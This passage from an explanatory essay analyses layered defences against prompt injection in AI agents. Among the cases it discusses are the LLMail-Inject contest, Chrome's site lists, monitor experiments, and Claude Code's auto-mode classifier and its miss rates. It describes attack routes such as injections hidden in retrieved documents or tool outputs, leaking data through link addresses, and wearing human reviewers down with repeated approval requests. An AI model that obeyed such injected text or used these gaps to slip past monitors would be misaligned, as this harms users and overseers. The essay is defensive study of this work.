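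A contest run mainly by Microsoft researchers shows that real defences can fail together more often than chance would predict. In *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), 839 participants attacked a simulated email assistant. Three of the detectors missed 39.6%, 23.9% and 11.9% of the 25,323 attacks that had got the assistant to call its email tool. If their misses had been independent, 1.1% of these attacks would have got past all three, but 4.4% did. The failures of a signature check and a detector are probably less correlated than those of three detectors, but it isn't safe to assume that they are independent.

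Stacking defences still helped. At the level where attackers also had to steal a figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, between 32% and 60% of the teams that tried a single defence beat it, depending on the defence, while 17% of those that tried the full stack beat it. Multiplying the separate rates would predict about 4%, but the teams that attempted the full stack may have been stronger than average. One kind of dependence even favoured the defenders, in that detected attacks triggered the email tool about 19% of the time and undetected ones only 4%, because text bland enough to pass a detector is often too bland to sway the model.

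A layer also can't stop attacks that bypass it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with invented rates. If a model refuses 60% of direct injections, an input classifier stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%, 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, get through. When the injection arrives in a retrieved document, which the input classifier doesn't scan, adding that classifier lowers the attacker's success only from 80% to 76%.

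For the same reason, a perfect detector would still leave 10 attacks in the design that exempts marked items. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) found this limit in their own gateway for tool calls, which sends only borderline inputs to a classifier. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, they replaced that classifier with a much stronger one, and the results barely changed because the gateway's other rules let the classifier affect at most 152 of 25,000 decisions.

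### Marks for what an item may do, detectors for what it says

Reading an item and acting on it carry very different risks, but the model so far covers both with a single admission decision. The accountant's agent could instead read any email that passes a detector and require a valid mark before deleting anything. Low coverage would then affect only items that contain a request for action. If 1% of the honest items in the example contain one, requiring both a mark and a clean screening for those items rejects about 4,000 honest items, compared with more than 400,000 if the requirement applies to every item.

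Google's Chrome browser divides the work in roughly this way. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two lists made for each task, one of sites whose content the agent may read and one of sites where it may also click and type. A classifier also checks every page, including those on listed sites, for injected instructions and can block actions based on them. Passing this check doesn't add a site to either list. The lists depend on a judgement of which sites are relevant to the task, so they are less certain than a signature check, but the component that makes that judgement never reads untrusted web pages. The first version of this system had only the list of sites where the agent may click and type.

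*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, November 2026) measured what each layer contributes. The experiment gave two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, 13 office and industrial tasks. In each attack, a document or other tool output contained a hostile instruction. One defence combined spotlighting with a detector, which was the same model prompted to act as a classifier. Another was a monitor outside the model that permitted only the actions the user's request called for. It checked no signatures, but it followed the same principle because only the user could authorise anything. Each model went through 156 attacks and 78 honest runs per defence.

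| Defence | 1.5B: attacks that succeeded | 1.5B: honest tasks completed | 7B: attacks that succeeded | 7B: honest tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 50% | 86% | 99% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 10% | 37% | 0% | 100% |
| Monitor | 1% | 71% | 8% | 99% |
| All three | 0% | 44% | 0% | 100% |

The monitor and the detector each stopped attacks that the other missed. With the larger model, all the attacks that got past the monitor came from one task, in which the user wanted a status report and the injected text contained an instruction to misstate the pressure in it. The agent was authorised to write the report, so only a check on its content could catch the attack. With the smaller model, the monitor blocked attacks that the detector had missed. The monitor also increased the number of honest tasks the smaller model completed, because it blocked unauthorised actions that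 the model took by mistake. Adding the detector reversed that gain, but didn't reduce the number of honest tasks the larger model completed.

The zeros come from fixed attacks on two weak models. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, the combined defence was no better than the monitor alone against a fully compromised model. They assumed that the detector fails completely in that case, so the result mainly shows that the monitor still works when the model is fully compromised.

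Signatures and screening also stop attacks that arrive by different routes. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested a system of six agents that analyses financial documents. Each agent signed its messages, and the others quarantined anything unsigned. Signing cut the success rate of attacks carried by messages between agents from 31% to 2.8%, but attacks in tool outputs still succeeded 43% of the time. Screening cut the rate for tool outputs to 9.5% but left the rate for messages at 31%. Using both, along with limits on each agent's tools and monitoring of the agents' messages, cut the rates to 1.2% for messages and 4.6% for tool outputs.

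The 2.8% is surprisingly low. Paul and Nandy say this is because injected instructions can't forge a signature, but an agent compromised by an injection could sign its own poisoned reply. They used a fixed set of attacks on models from 2024, so the pattern is more informative than the exact percentages.

### A middle course for unmarked items

A system can accept an unmarked item but restrict what happens next, rather than reject it or treat it like any other. Then, even if many honest items are unmarked, the restrictions cause delay or inconvenience but few of those items are lost.

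Links are a good example. An agent can leak private data by opening a web address that contains it, as in the ForcedLeak attack. Allowing only well-known sites doesn't fully prevent this, because many of them redirect visitors elsewhere. It also produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a narrower test, which looks up the exact address in an index of public pages. The crawler that builds the index has no access to anyone's conversations, so an address containing a user's bank balance is very unlikely to be there. The agent automatically opens any address in the index; otherwise, it tries another source or the user gets a warning. OpenAI points out that this protects only against leaks through the address, and the page itself may still contain hostile instructions.

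Similar treatment works for other unmarked items. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes how a company can use a directory of vetted tools and try any unlisted tool in a sandbox before giving it real data. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) discusses having an agent without permissions convert untrusted text into a few fixed types of data, with no free text, before a more powerful agent uses it. This resembles the separation in CaMeL and has similar drawbacks. Developers have to design it for each application, and agents sometimes fail because the conversion has removed something they needed.

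A fixed limit on what an agent can do helps even when nobody can tell whether the text it reads is trustworthy. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds and will sometimes meet a convincing liar. The employer's software caps what each customer can receive, which limits the loss even when the worker believes the lie.

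Many of these schemes fall back on asking a person, which is a much weaker safeguard than it sounds. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused a coding agent's actions. Each session included a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and only about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests did. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, and the testers weren't risking their own files. Even so, reviewers sent 400,000 unmarked items would approve most of them, including dangerous ones.

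Attackers can also keep asking for approval. If a careful reviewer wrongly approves one hostile request in 10, and each decision is independent, the chance of at least one approval in 20 requests is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Aljumaily and colleagues therefore suggest a fixed limit on approval requests per task, after which the software automatically refuses the rest.

### Exemptions in a working product

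In auto mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, exempts a list of trusted actions from screening, such as reading a file or editing one inside the current project. It sends most other actions to a classifier.

The weak point is the exemption list. Users can add their own rules, and nearly half of active command-line users had done so by June 2026. Anthropic found that many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, which is almost the same as allowing everything. In the model's terms, these users had raised k themselves. Auto mode ignores rules this broad, so the commands they cover go to the classifier.

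Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a two-stage classifier. A quick check flags any doubtful action, and a slower one rechecks only the flagged actions. An action therefore goes ahead if either stage clears it.

| | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
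| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

This is the same trade-off as in the invented example. Accepting either stage's approval removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through roughly three times as many dangerous actions. A 17% miss rate is a large improvement for users who would otherwise have turned off every check. Anthropic says it is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews each action carefully.

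Auto mode is also designed to keep its layers from failing together. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the tools' output or the agent's explanations, so text in the output that has influenced the agent can't reach the classifier directly. Anthropic's injection probes screen the tools' output separately.

In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no injection succeeded in 720 attempts on three Claude models with auto mode on. The average success rate on these models without auto mode was only 0.09%, so the test could show little about how much auto mode helps. The effect was clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where a comparable reviewer in OpenAI's Codex cut the success rate from 19.0% to 5.8%. The attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, so neither result shows how well the layers would resist attacks designed to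 get past them.

### Watching a source after admitting it

A source that was rightly marked as trusted can later come under an attacker's control. For example, Claude Code's agent can hand part of a job to a second agent, which may then read a hostile web page. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the assignment when the agent hands it over, and the second agent's whole record of actions when it returns. If something looks wrong, the first agent gets the results with a warning attached.

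Marks make this kind of monitoring easier because they tie many items to one source, so weak evidence can add up. Suppose a thief uses a stolen key to sign 20 hostile orders, and a poor detector catches each with a probability of only 30%. If the company suspends any key that causes three or more alarms in 20 orders, it will catch the thief about 96% of the time. An honest manager whose orders each have a 1% chance of a false alarm will face suspension about once in 1,000 such batches. (Both figures assume that the alarms are independent, and a manager with an unusual job may cause many more.)

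Strangers without marks can avoid this by using a new name for every message. Public logs such as Certificate Transparency also let outsiders count what a key has signed without access to the company's own records. But the thief's first order has a 70% chance of passing unnoticed, and the thief doesn't need the other 19 if the first one empties the Invoices folder.
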